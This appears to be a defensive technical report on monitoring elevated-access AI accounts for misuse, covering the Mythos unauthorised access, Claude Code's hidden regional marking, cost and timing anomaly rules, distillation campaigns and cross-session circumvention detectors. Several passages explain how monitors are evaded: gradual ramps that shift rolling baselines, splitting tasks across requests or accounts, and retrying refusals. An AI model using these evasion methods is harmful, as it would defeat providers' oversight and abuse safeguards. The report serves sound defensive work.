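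One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed the format Anthropic used for other models' online locations, and the group used it to guess where Mythos was. According to extracts from Bloomberg's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites instead, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice.

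The account came from an unnamed person, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) noted that screenshots and a live demonstration supported it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

The contractor's credentials were genuine, so a login from the usual place and device would have passed every check in this section. If other members used the same credentials from their own homes, a check for credentials being used in several places might have caught them. A more dependable control is for the server to accept only accounts approved for the specific model requested. An evaluator approved only for other models then couldn't use the model even if they knew its address.

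Such a list is harder to maintain as access widens. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said that thousands of people across about 40 companies probably had access to Mythos and that a leak was nearly inevitable.

### Anthropic's hidden time-zone check

Anthropic had meanwhile been trying to identify unauthorised resellers through Claude Code, its coding tool. On 30 June 2026, a pseudonymous developer, Thereallo (2026), published the detection code in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. The code ran only when someone had set Claude Code to send requests to a server other than Anthropic's, such as a company gateway or a reseller. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, and compared the server's name with the names of Chinese AI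 developers and a list of domains, many belonging to Chinese companies or resellers.

Claude Code then hid the result in a sentence giving the model the date. If the time zone was Chinese, it wrote "2026/06/30" instead of "2026-06-30", and it used one of four nearly identical apostrophes in "Today's" depending on the server's name. Anyone who knew the code could read the result from the request, but users were unlikely to notice it.

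Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, reproduced the behaviour and traced it to version 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on 2 April. The list held 147 domains. He found no code that checked the user's IP address or whether a VPN was running, so descriptions of the code as a VPN detector were wrong. He did not capture live traffic, and he noted that the marker would reach Anthropic only if the other server passed on the full prompt.

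Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called the hidden code an experiment that began in March. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, he said it was meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. The team had since introduced stronger measures, and he said the next release would remove the code. Noqta (2026) reported that it was removed in version 2.1.197 on 2 July and that the list of changes did not include the removal.

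Requests that pass through a known reseller's server are fairly specific evidence of resale. A time zone is much weaker evidence, because millions of people share it and anyone can change the setting in seconds. Thereallo argued that any serious adversary could evade both parts of the check, so it would mostly catch developers with unusual but legitimate set-ups.

Anthropic had some reason for secrecy, since resellers can avoid a check they know about. But a company can disclose that it collects time zones and server names without publishing its list of suspect servers. Customers with elevated permissions often handle confidential work and need to know what the provider's software sends back.

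### Travelling staff and users from restricted regions

The time-zone check was also a poor match for the rule it helped to enforce, which depends on ownership as well as location. Anthropic bars use of its services in certain regions, including China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it argued that governments there can compel businesses under their control to share data. It therefore extended the ban to organisations more than 50% owned by companies in those regions. RTÉ reported that the ban applies wherever those organisations operate.

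The ownership rule covers the Berlin subsidiary of a Chinese company, even though its staff log in from Germany on German time. A Chinese citizen who works for a British bank in London isn't covered, although her laptop may still be on Shanghai time after a visit home. Ownership records can show that the subsidiary is covered. The bank employee's nationality is irrelevant to the rule, and a monitor shouldn't use her time zone as a stand-in for it.

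Identity documents are stronger evidence than a time zone, but providing them is a greater burden on the user. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a picture of themselves. Osawa's *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* describes a Beijing startup founder who lost access to Claude Code after the policy was announced and did not know whether it was the cause. A provider that suspends an account on regional grounds should state the rule it applied, so that a user it has misjudged can respond with the right document.

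A location rule can treat regions unequally even if it never mentions a country. Nabi and colleagues found location errors of more than 100 km for 66–72% of their observations in Africa, compared with 9–20% in Europe. An impossible-travel rule with a 100 km cut-off would therefore probably flag honest users in Nairobi far more often than in Paris. Two of the databases placed Fiji's satellite users in the United States. Providers can find such problems by measuring the false positive rate (the share of legitimate accounts that a check wrongly flags) separately for each region and for mobile users.

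Frequent travellers need an easy way to clear an alert. GeoComply suggests asking suspicious users to share GPS, Wi-Fi and mobile-network data. This would tell the provider exactly where a customer's employee is, which could reveal a confidential client visit. If the employee has a hardware key, the provider can instead ask her to log in again with it. This takes a tester who has just landed in Singapore a few seconds, doesn't disclose her hotel, and stops someone there who has only a copy of her session token.

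## Abnormal API call patterns

A thief who logs in from the right city on a plausible device may still use the model differently from the account's owner. The provider can look for such differences in its record of API calls. An API call is one request from a program to the provider's servers, and the reply. When a tester at Aldermere Bank asks a coding tool to review the login page, the tool sends the bank's API key, the name of a model, some text and a list of tools the model may use. The server returns an answer or an error code. A single question may take one call, and a long task may take hundreds.

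### What a provider can measure without reading prompts

Providers need many facts about each call to bill customers and keep the service running, including the endpoint. An endpoint is the server address for a particular function, such as generating text or creating an API key.

| Measurement | What it may reveal | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of calls and text | Resale, or bulk copying of the model's answers | A deadline, or a new automated job |
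| Timing | A thief working while the owner sleeps | A scheduled overnight job, or an emergency |
| Cost of a session | A stolen key, or an agent stuck in a loop | A developer pasting a whole codebase into every prompt |
| Model | Someone looking for the most capable model a key can reach | A team comparing a new release with its usual model |
| Endpoint | An intruder creating keys to keep access | A new administrator setting up a project |
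| Tools requested | An agent or insider moving from reading code to running commands | An approved test entering its next phase |
| Error rate | Someone guessing model names or trying out stolen keys | An expired key, or a bug in a software update |
| Similarity across accounts | One operator behind many accounts | A company spreading one queue of jobs over several keys |

In the row on tools, the name of a tool is metadata, but the command the model passes to it is content. A provider that records only names can tell that an agent ran a command, but not whether the command listed files or deleted them.

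Error codes are easy to overlook because a failed call does no harm. The group that guessed the online location of Mythos Preview in April may have made several failed calls before finding the right address. A broken program can fail far more often, but it usually repeats the same mistake, whereas a person exploring what a key can do is more likely to try several models or endpoints.

Faults in ordinary software can look like misuse in other ways too. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* gives the example of a clinic that sends a diagnostic model unusual volumes or types of query. The clinic may be using the model on the wrong patients, or someone may have connected its systems incorrectly.

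### Three ways to set a threshold

A fixed limit applies one number to an account, such as 1,000 calls an hour. It works from the first day and is easy to explain to a customer. It changes only when someone resets it, so an attacker can't shift it gradually. But it is hard to choose a number that suits accounts of very different sizes. Fixed limits work best where the approval specifies the number. For example, Aldermere declared six users, so a seventh identifier is a clear departure regardless of the bank's usual level of activity.

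Comparing an account's activity with its own past accounts for its size and habits, and is well suited to detecting stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Three weeks is long enough for a change in habits to show. The comparison does not help with new accounts or those of dishonest applicants.

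A provider can compare an account's activity with that of similar customers. If a firm applied to review code but uses far more computing than other code reviewers, the provider has reason to ask why, even in the firm's first week. Choosing a fair comparison group is difficult in a small programme, where only a handful of teams may test power grids and those teams may have little in common. The comparison also fails if one operator controls the whole group, because accounts running the same scheme will all look normal beside each other.

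### Cloudflare's rule for unusual spending

Cloudflare sells a gateway that sits between a company's staff and the AI models they use. *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, by Lu, Johnson and Kumar, explains how the gateway picks out unusual sessions, using traffic from Cloudflare's own staff and software. A session is a run of related requests, and the rule combines two comparisons of its cost.

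The first is with the account's own sessions over the previous 30 days. Cloudflare takes their 95th percentile, the cost that 95% of the sessions did not exceed, and doubles it. The second is with a floor of $200. Only 1% of sessions across the whole company reached that amount. A session has to exceed both figures to raise an alert:

alert if session cost > 2 × the account's 95th percentile, and session cost > $200

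Suppose the 95th percentile of a user's session costs is $60, so twice that is $120. A $150 session is unusual for this user but below the floor, so it raises no alert. A $260 session exceeds both $120 and the floor, so it raises an alert. The table covers two more accounts.

| Account's 95th percentile | Twice that figure | New session | Unusual for this account? | Above the $200 floor? | Alert |
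|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $120 | $150 | Yes | No | No |
| $60 | $120 | $260 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $400 | $800 | $500 | No | Yes | No |
| $5 | $10 | $50 | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a problem with Cloudflare's rule. Lu and colleagues argue against fixed limits because they could miss a tenfold change, such as when an agent that always spends $5 runs a $50 session. Their own rule also misses this change because it has a $200 floor. The floor is meant to spare administrators from investigating small sums, which is sensible for monitoring spending.

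A spending floor makes less sense for detecting misuse, because the cost of a session is a poor measure of the harm it can do. A thief who wants one working exploit from a restricted model might spend only $50. A provider could lower the floor for accounts with elevated permissions, but it would then have more alerts to review. Alternatively, it could apply the same two-part rule to another measure, such as the number of different tools an account uses in a day.

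Cloudflare treats an alert as a reason for an administrator to ask what happened, not as proof of wrongdoing. The system does not block anyone, and sometimes the administrator finds that a developer needs advice on writing shorter prompts.

### How growth shifts a rolling baseline

The 30-day window moves forward every day, so the alert threshold rises and falls with the account's usage. This prevents a team that has taken on more work from triggering alerts indefinitely, but it also lets misuse become part of the baseline.

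Suppose the window for the user with a 95th percentile of $60 holds 100 sessions. Someone who has stolen the account runs six sessions at $195 each, below the $200 floor. More than 5% of the sessions now cost $195, so the 95th percentile rises to $195 and the alert level to $390. Six more sessions at $385 raise the alert level to $770. After twelve sessions and no alerts, the thief can spend almost four times as much in a session as at the start. The rule sets no minimum time for this, and a busy account could run twelve sessions in a day or two.

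In what security researchers call a boiling-frog attack, a user increases their API use gradually so that a rolling baseline adjusts to it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) traces one of its evasion methods, a gradual ramp, to this attack. A provider can make the attack harder by keeping a second baseline that doesn't update automatically, such as the account's use in its first three months or the use the customer declared. If the rolling baseline drifts far from the fixed one, the provider should ask the customer why before accepting the new level as normal. Legitimate growth will also trigger this check, but a customer that has hired more testers can explain that in a short email.

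### Why agents break simple volume rules

Suppose one of Aldermere's testers makes about 80 calls a day when she works by hand. One morning she asks an agent to check 50 login pages, and the agent calls the model 20 times for each page, making 1,000 calls for one task. A limit of 500 calls a day would flag her. If the bank raised the limit to 5,000 to allow for agents, a thief typing prompts by hand would stay far below it and not be flagged.

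Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes a related problem with proposals to make computing companies check their customers. The checks were designed for large customers committing to long training runs, but requests to a finished model are small, numerous, and often automated.

Scoring whole sessions, as Cloudflare does, removes some of the difficulty, because a session is closer to a task than a call is. Giving people and agents separate identities also helps. Lu and colleagues contrast an agent that summarises support tickets every three hours, with little variation, with a person who works at irregular times and has long sessions on hard problems. A sudden two-hour session would be unusual only for the agent, but if both use the same key, the person's irregular use will hide the change. Flexport, a logistics company and an early user of Cloudflare's system, found that shared keys made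 it almost impossible to tell who was using an AI service.

Separate identities work best for agents that repeat one job. A security team's agent, by contrast, may review code on Monday, test a web server on Tuesday and write a report on Wednesday, so it has no regular pattern to depart from. Its call counts also depend on how many of its attempts fail. Limits taken from the approval are therefore more useful than the agent's history. The team can state which tools the agent needs, how long a task should run and how much it may spend, and the team's software can stop the agent when it reaches a limit.

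### Detectors that look for new actions and repeated harm

A monitor can avoid the problem of volume by looking for actions an account has not taken before. Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes a detector that does this for administrative activity on AI services. It raises a finding called "New AI API Method" when an account does something in a project, folder or organisation for the first time, or for the first time in a while. In security, "persistence" refers to the ways an intruder keeps access after getting in.

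The finding includes the account's email address, the method called and the AI resources the call may have affected. The record also has fields for the caller's IP address and software. An investigator can use these details to judge whether the project needed the action and whether the account's real owner took it. Google Cloud rates the finding as low severity, which seems right because a new administrator could trigger several in their first week. The finding covers administrative activity, so a thief who only sends prompts with a stolen key may not trigger it.

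In the system Microsoft described in 2025 for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, classifiers first label harmful material in prompts and answers by category and severity. A second stage, "abuse pattern capture", scores the customer on how often this material appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is rising and whether the behaviour looks intentional. For example, repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards raise the score.

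The score therefore depends on software that analyzes the content, even though the pattern consists of counts and trends. The score also needs to be adjusted for users with elevated permissions. A penetration testing team requests attack code every working day, so a high and steady count may only reflect the team's normal work.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Google's detector examines one account's actions at a time, and Microsoft's scores one customer's behaviour. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, most deployed defences against model copying also analyse one account at a time. Some operators spread their work across so many accounts that no single account looks unusual.

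The clearest examples come from distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes authorised distillation, a common way to make smaller and cheaper models, from the adversarial kind. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 exchanges per account.

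In September, Anthropic published figures for further campaigns. Dividing the number of requests by the number of accounts and days gives a rough estimate of the daily request volume that monitoring a single account would have shown.

| Developer Anthropic named | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Ten days | Under 6 |
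| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | One day, at the peak | About 860 |

Six requests a day is light use even for someone typing by hand, and a developer with a coding agent could easily make 860. Some accounts will have been busier than these averages, but no sensible volume limit would catch the Moonshot accounts without also catching a large share of honest customers.

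The content of the Moonshot requests would not have helped much either. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was forwarding requests from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, so the questions came from people doing real work. In other campaigns, the prompts did follow a pattern, but it was visible only in bulk. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

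### Finding the common operator

Anthropic linked accounts partly through metadata. In the DeepSeek campaign, it found synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and identical patterns of use across accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A whole group of accounts switching together is harder to explain than one account switching, which would mean little because many customers try a new model on its first day.

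Operators try to obscure these links. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats this mixing as a central difficulty and proposes comparing a whole window of traffic, possibly from many users, with a baseline of benign traffic.

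Timing can link accounts even without payment records or prompts, as Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, shows. Imagine eight copies of a program sharing forty accounts. Each copy sends a request, waits for the answer and then sends its next request through another account. At most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and the number stays close to eight, because a new request begins soon after an old one ends. Forty unrelated customers would be busy in varying numbers. Khilar measures the difference with a ratio:

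R = variance of the number of busy accounts / sum of each account's own variance

Variance measures how much a number fluctuates. If two accounts are each busy half the time, each has a variance of 1/4, and the two variances sum to 1/2. If the accounts are independent, the variance of their total is also 1/2, and R is 1. If they take turns so that exactly one is always busy, the total never changes, and R is 0.

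In one of Khilar's tests, a random group of 40 simulated ordinary users had a ratio of 1.11. The ratio was 0.096 for a simulated campaign that picked an account at random for each request, and 0.097 for a legitimate company that spread its jobs over ten keys in the same way. A low ratio is therefore good evidence that accounts share a machine or a program, but it can't show whether the sharing is improper.

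Khilar also examined three separate hours of real traffic from Chutes, a public platform for running AI models. In one hour, a search of all active accounts found 46 that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would typically have produced a gap of about 60 requests between the busiest and quietest of these accounts, instead of eight. One program was almost certainly rotating requests among them. Nobody outside the platform knows whether that program belonged to a reseller, a distiller or an ordinary business.

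The method was much better at extending a list of suspects than at finding the first one. Khilar added simulated campaigns to the real traffic and gave the detector a fifth of each campaign's accounts as a starting point. For four kinds of campaign, a randomly chosen campaign account ranked above a randomly chosen real one at least 94% of the time within 20 minutes. With no starting point, the detector failed to find an added campaign in any of the three hours. An operator can also evade detection by tying each copy of the program to one account, which has no drawback if the provider's limits on each account are loose. An alarm threshold that worked for one hour of heavy traffic did not work for another, so Khilar advises each provider to set the threshold from its own past traffic.

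Linking accounts changes how providers respond to abuse as well as how they detect it. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them individually. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99%.

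These campaigns targeted public models. As of September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and an operator would struggle to get thousands of fake companies through a trusted access programme's checks. A more likely problem is many people sharing one approved account. Anthropic found an ordinary account being shared this way while investigating a grant application for poxvirus research. A reseller was using the account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account's logins came through proxies that a banned network of accounts had also used.

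A vetted customer that resold access might use its own office connection and leave no such link. But if Aldermere's six testers had forty sessions running at once, OpenAI could ask the bank which sessions were agents and who had started each one.

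## Signs of attempts to get around safeguards

Some users with elevated access make circumvention attempts, in which they try to get something from a model or access scheme that its safeguards or terms still forbid. Call counts can show that an account is unusually busy, but to recognise a circumvention attempt, a monitor usually also needs to know what the user requested, whether the model refused, and how one request relates to the next.

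### Four signs of circumvention

One sign is a refusal followed by many nearly identical requests. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) measures the similarity of two messages by splitting each into overlapping three-word runs, then dividing the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. If each message has 18 runs and they share 14, the similarity is 14/22, or 0.64. Corll's detector raises a conversation's risk score when at least three consecutive pairs exceed 0.5. A faulty program may also resend a request hundreds of times, but usually without the changes that someone trying to get past a refusal tends to make.

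Someone may also spread a forbidden task over several sessions or accounts. Each session looks like ordinary work, so the sign is what the sessions have in common, such as a target or outputs that fit together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign against thirty victims that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had divided the campaign into small tasks that looked defensive, and Anthropic identified it by combining evidence from separate sessions.

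In other cases, the request stays much the same while its stated purpose changes. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for repeated attempts after refusals. Its example is a user who asks a company's travel assistant for a phishing email, supposedly for security testing, and keeps steering towards malicious content after several refusals. Honest users also explain themselves after a refusal, but their explanations should be consistent with each other and with their approved application for access. A monitor can flag contradictions, such as a user who claims to be a student and ten minutes later claims to be a bank's security chief.

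Finally, someone not covered by the approval may use an approved account, which providers' terms forbid. A simple rule can catch an unknown user identifier in a single request. If the outsider has an approved person's login, the monitor has to look for a departure from the account's usual work, such as a new client's name or a task nobody on the team was doing. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for differential access, recommended extra logging of approved security researchers partly to detect stolen credentials.

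### Why judging requests separately misses these signs

A safeguard that scores each request separately compares the score with an alert threshold, then allows or blocks the request. Earlier requests don't affect the result.

If each variation of a forbidden request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The successful request raises no alert because the safeguard has classified it as harmless. The evidence of a circumvention attempt is the run of refusals before it, which the safeguard no longer evaluates.

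A safeguard may classify each request correctly and still fail to detect a harmful task that a user has split across several requests. A login form, an email template and instructions for hosting a website all have legitimate uses, but together they can make a phishing kit. Lowering the alert threshold enough to block each part would also block web developers. No threshold can solve this, because no single request contains the information that distinguishes a phisher from a developer.

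A change in a user's stated purpose also can't be seen from the final request alone, because that request contains one plausible reason and the reasons that contradict it are in earlier requests.

### The providers' case for monitoring requests together

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a policy in effect since 9 June 2026, describes two kinds of misuse that checking each request separately can miss. One is sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. The other is a larger campaign, such as state-sponsored espionage or data extortion, which classifiers can detect only by analysing many requests. In September, Anthropic added that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across sessions and accounts, and concluded that analysing each interaction and immediately discarding the data was not enough.

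OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) makes a similar case. It lists repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts, threats disguised as routine research, and the risk that AI agents will keep acting after a user tells them to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that its existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention evaluated each interaction individually.

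Neither company published detection rates with its argument, but the reasoning is sound and independent studies support it. The history a monitor needs depends on the misuse. A few hours of records may be enough to detect a run of refusals, but detecting a campaign spread over a month requires a month of records or a summary of them. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*.

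### How a running score works

A monitor can take earlier requests into account by adding up their scores. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 10 and raises an alert for any single score of 7 or more. The monitor also raises an alert when the scores from the past 24 hours add up to 12 or more.

| Request | Score | Total for the past 24 hours | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:10 | 3 | 3 | No |
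| Monday, 11:40 | 5 | 8 | No |
| Monday, 16:05 | 2 | 10 | No |
| Tuesday, 08:30 | 4 | 14 | Yes |

No single request scores 7 or higher, but the fourth brings the total above 12. If the fourth request had arrived at noon on Tuesday, the two oldest scores would have expired and the total would have been 6.

A seven-day window would catch the slower user, but it would also count more honest work. A tester who makes three requests a day, each scoring 2, never exceeds 6 in a one-day window but would reach 12 in a seven-day window by the end of the second day. A longer window therefore needs a higher alert line, and a provider may want to run a short and a long window together.

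Averaging the scores would defeat the purpose. The four scores in the table average 3.5, and so would forty requests with the same mix of scores. Corll proves that if every message in a conversation has the same score, any weighted average equals that score, no matter how long the conversation is. His alternative starts with the most suspicious message and adds to its score:

conversation score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with any suspicious phrase + bonuses

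The bonuses apply when a conversation contains several kinds of suspicious phrase, steadily rising scores or near-identical messages. Four messages that each score 0.5 average 0.5, which is below Corll's alert threshold of 0.7, but his formula gives 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, even without a bonus.

In Corll's test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). He had assembled most of the attacks from phrases in a public collection. The detector recognises fixed phrases and caught nothing in two other collections where the attackers used innocuous language throughout. It is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the multiplier from 0.375 to 0.4 increased detection from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a whole group of conversations whose highest score was 0.3 could then reach 0.7.

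Heavy honest use can bring a user's cumulative score close to the alert threshold. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a study of how to detect model copying, tested its score on several types of heavy user. The most demanding type asked rapid questions, as if revising for an exam. The 95th percentile of their scores was 0.57, against a threshold of 0.6. None of the users triggered a false alarm.

### How well detectors have performed

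Researchers have tested detectors that combine evidence from one conversation, from all of a user's sessions, or from many accounts.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 conversations between users and AI agents, including some in which the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. They compared a monitor that read only the agent's current message with one that read everything up to that point.

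The detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) also works within single sessions. It reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The detector updates its memory of the session with each word or word fragment, so it can raise an alert partway through an answer.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) extended the search to all of a user's sessions. Experts first list the components of each attack, such as the three parts of a phishing kit. A model then reads the AI's answers in each session and marks which components they contain. The detector adds those components to the user's inventory and raises an alert when the inventory contains a set fraction of any attack's components. It does not use the reasons users give, so changing the stated purpose does not affect detection.

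Brown and colleagues combined evidence from different accounts in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores each request for suspicion.
2. The system groups the request with others on similar subjects, whichever accounts they came from.
3. It adds up the highest scores in the group, after removing duplicates.
4. If enough of the scores are moderately high and their total crosses a threshold, a language model reads the suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

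A very suspicious request goes straight to the last step. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay, because the language model rarely has to read a group.

| Detector | Evidence combined | Misuse caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues: current message | None | 78% of divided tasks | At most 10% of harmless conversations |
| Pramod and colleagues: full history | One conversation | 96% of divided tasks | At most 10% of harmless conversations |
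| Alfano and colleagues | One session | 93% of harmful passages | 5.4% of harmless sessions |
| Isak and Dressman: separate sessions | One session | 45% of attacks | 4% of alerts |
| Isak and Dressman: inventory | One user's sessions | 75% of attacks | About 5% of alerts |
| Brown and colleagues: standard monitor | One session | 75% of campaigns | 2.7% of harmless conversations |
| Brown and colleagues: grouped requests | Many accounts | 81–87% of campaigns | 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations |

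Comparisons within each study are more informative than comparisons between studies, because the researchers counted different things. For instance, knowing that 4% of alerts were false alarms isn't enough to calculate what share of honest users the detector flagged.

In Isak and Dressman's test, a simpler method that gave a model the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions caught 72% of attacks. Most of the improvement over checking each session separately therefore came from examining the sessions together rather than from keeping an inventory. The inventory method can't find an attack that no expert has listed, and the version they tested would miss an attack spread over several user IDs.

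The results for Brown and colleagues in the table come from traffic with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one. When they raised the ratio to a hundred to one, the grouped monitor caught 66% of campaigns and the standard monitor 55%, with both flagging about 1.5% of harmless conversations. To catch 85% of campaigns, the grouped monitor had to flag 4.3% of harmless conversations and the standard monitor 9.0%. A large provider probably has far more than a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, so detecting campaigns would be harder than in either test.

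Six people also spent two months trying to get past the grouped monitor. The monitor helped against repeated attempts to get around a model's safeguards with prompts, because people reused variations of the same request under different user IDs. Brown and colleagues caution that someone who works hard to disguise their tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

A monitor can also catch a campaign but raise the alert at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues checked whether each monitor's first alert came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The monitor with the full history did this in only 17% of divided tasks, even at its best setting. It usually raised the alert too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. A version that read the same history but judged only the agent's actions succeeded in 43%.

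Monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, even monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms, which makes sense if an alert interrupts the user's work. But a refused request is still useful evidence for a provider looking for attempts to get around safeguards, as long as the monitor records it without treating it as completed misuse.

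### Why authorised testers trigger the same signs

Ordinary security work can produce most of these patterns. A tester at Aldermere Bank may repeat a request after a refusal because someone forgot to turn Daybreak on. Her colleagues may split a test, and their stated purpose will change as they move from finding a flaw to checking the fix. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company's safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate activity.

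Alfano and colleagues' detector flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions and, with the same settings, 5.73% of 750 harmless security requests. A coding session contains many requests, so the gap per request is larger than these percentages suggest. However, the security requests came from a test for mistaken refusals and may be harder to judge than a typical tester's work. If Aldermere's requests were similar and its six testers each made 80 a day by hand, the detector would flag about 27 a day.

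The studies that combined evidence across sessions or accounts don't solve this problem. Brown and colleagues treated exercises in exploiting software flaws as forbidden and drew their harmless traffic from coding and web tasks. Under those rules, a Daybreak Red user doing approved work would count as an attacker. In Isak and Dressman's inventory, components never expire. A tester who builds fake phishing campaigns to train the bank's staff could soon collect every part of a phishing kit, and nothing in the method would clear her afterwards.

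Asking the user for a reason helps only a little. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) treats a claim of authorisation as useful for sorting requests, but not as proof. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals that hinder defenders, classed "authorized" as a strong signal of legitimate work and "our network" as a weak one, but users can type either phrase whether or not it is true.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents cannot reliably verify authorisation, but that refusing every test of live systems would make the agents unusable for security professionals. Trusted access programmes move part of the verification outside the conversation, but a provider still has to check each suspicious series of requests against what it approved.

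### Facts that separate testing from misuse

Four facts are particularly useful for this. Metadata can establish some of them, but others require content or evidence from outside the provider's records.

| Fact | What metadata can establish | What needs content | What needs outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether the user, project, model and date match the approval | Whether the task is the approved kind of work | Whether the customer's needs have changed |
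| Target ownership | Nothing reliable | Which system the request concerns | Who owns it and whether they agreed to the test |
| Timing | Whether requests fall within the test period or closely follow a refusal | Whether closely timed requests belong to one task | Whether the customer moved the test dates |
| Response to a warning | Whether requests stop, continue or move to another account | Whether the user changed the task or only the stated reason | Whether a letter sent in reply is genuine |

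Who owns the target is usually the most informative signal, because the same technique can be legitimate on one server and criminal on another. OpenAI also applies its authorisation rule to accounts, networks and data, so a list of approved server names may not cover everything a tester can attack. Timing takes less effort to check but is easier to satisfy, since an insider can work during the approved test. Stopping after a warning is also weak evidence of honesty, because a thief may stop to avoid attention, just as an honest tester may stop to ask what went wrong.

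Suppose one of Aldermere's testers sends five near-identical requests about the payment company's server on 12 January, within the dates the company agreed to, and her running score crosses the alert line. She stops when the warning arrives and shows her manager the requests.

On 19 January, the same pattern appears on her account. The bank's own approval is still valid, so the user, project, model and date all match. The content shows that the target is again the payment company's server, and the permission to test it has expired. After a warning, the requests resume from a colleague's account with a different stated purpose. Metadata shows the move to another account, but someone has to compare the content to confirm that the task is the same.

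The bank would do better to score how far a request departs from the approval than to raise the alert threshold for its testers. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also help an insider whose misuse resembles the testers' daily work. Under the scoring approach, an exploit request might add 0 points if its target is on that day's list and 5 if it isn't. The tester's five requests on 12 January would then add nothing. On 19 January, the third request would bring the total to 15 and trigger an alert. The bank can add this scoring to the software that already checks its agents' targets.

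## Weighing signals, responding to alerts and testing the monitor

If misuse is rare, even a good detector mostly flags honest users. A provider therefore needs to know how likely an alert is to be correct before deciding how to respond. A phone call to an innocent customer takes a few minutes, but a mistaken suspension can cut off a security team while it is responding to an attack.

### Why most alerts are false

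Suppose a provider has 10,000 approved accounts and someone is misusing 10 of them. A detector catches 90% of the misused accounts and has a false positive rate of 1%, so it also flags 1% of the legitimate ones:

misused accounts flagged = 10 × 0.90 = 9

legitimate accounts flagged = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

precision = 9 / 109 ≈ 8%

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are misusing the model. Here it is about 1 in 12. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest accounts, but there are 999 honest accounts for every misused one, so most alerts concern honest customers.

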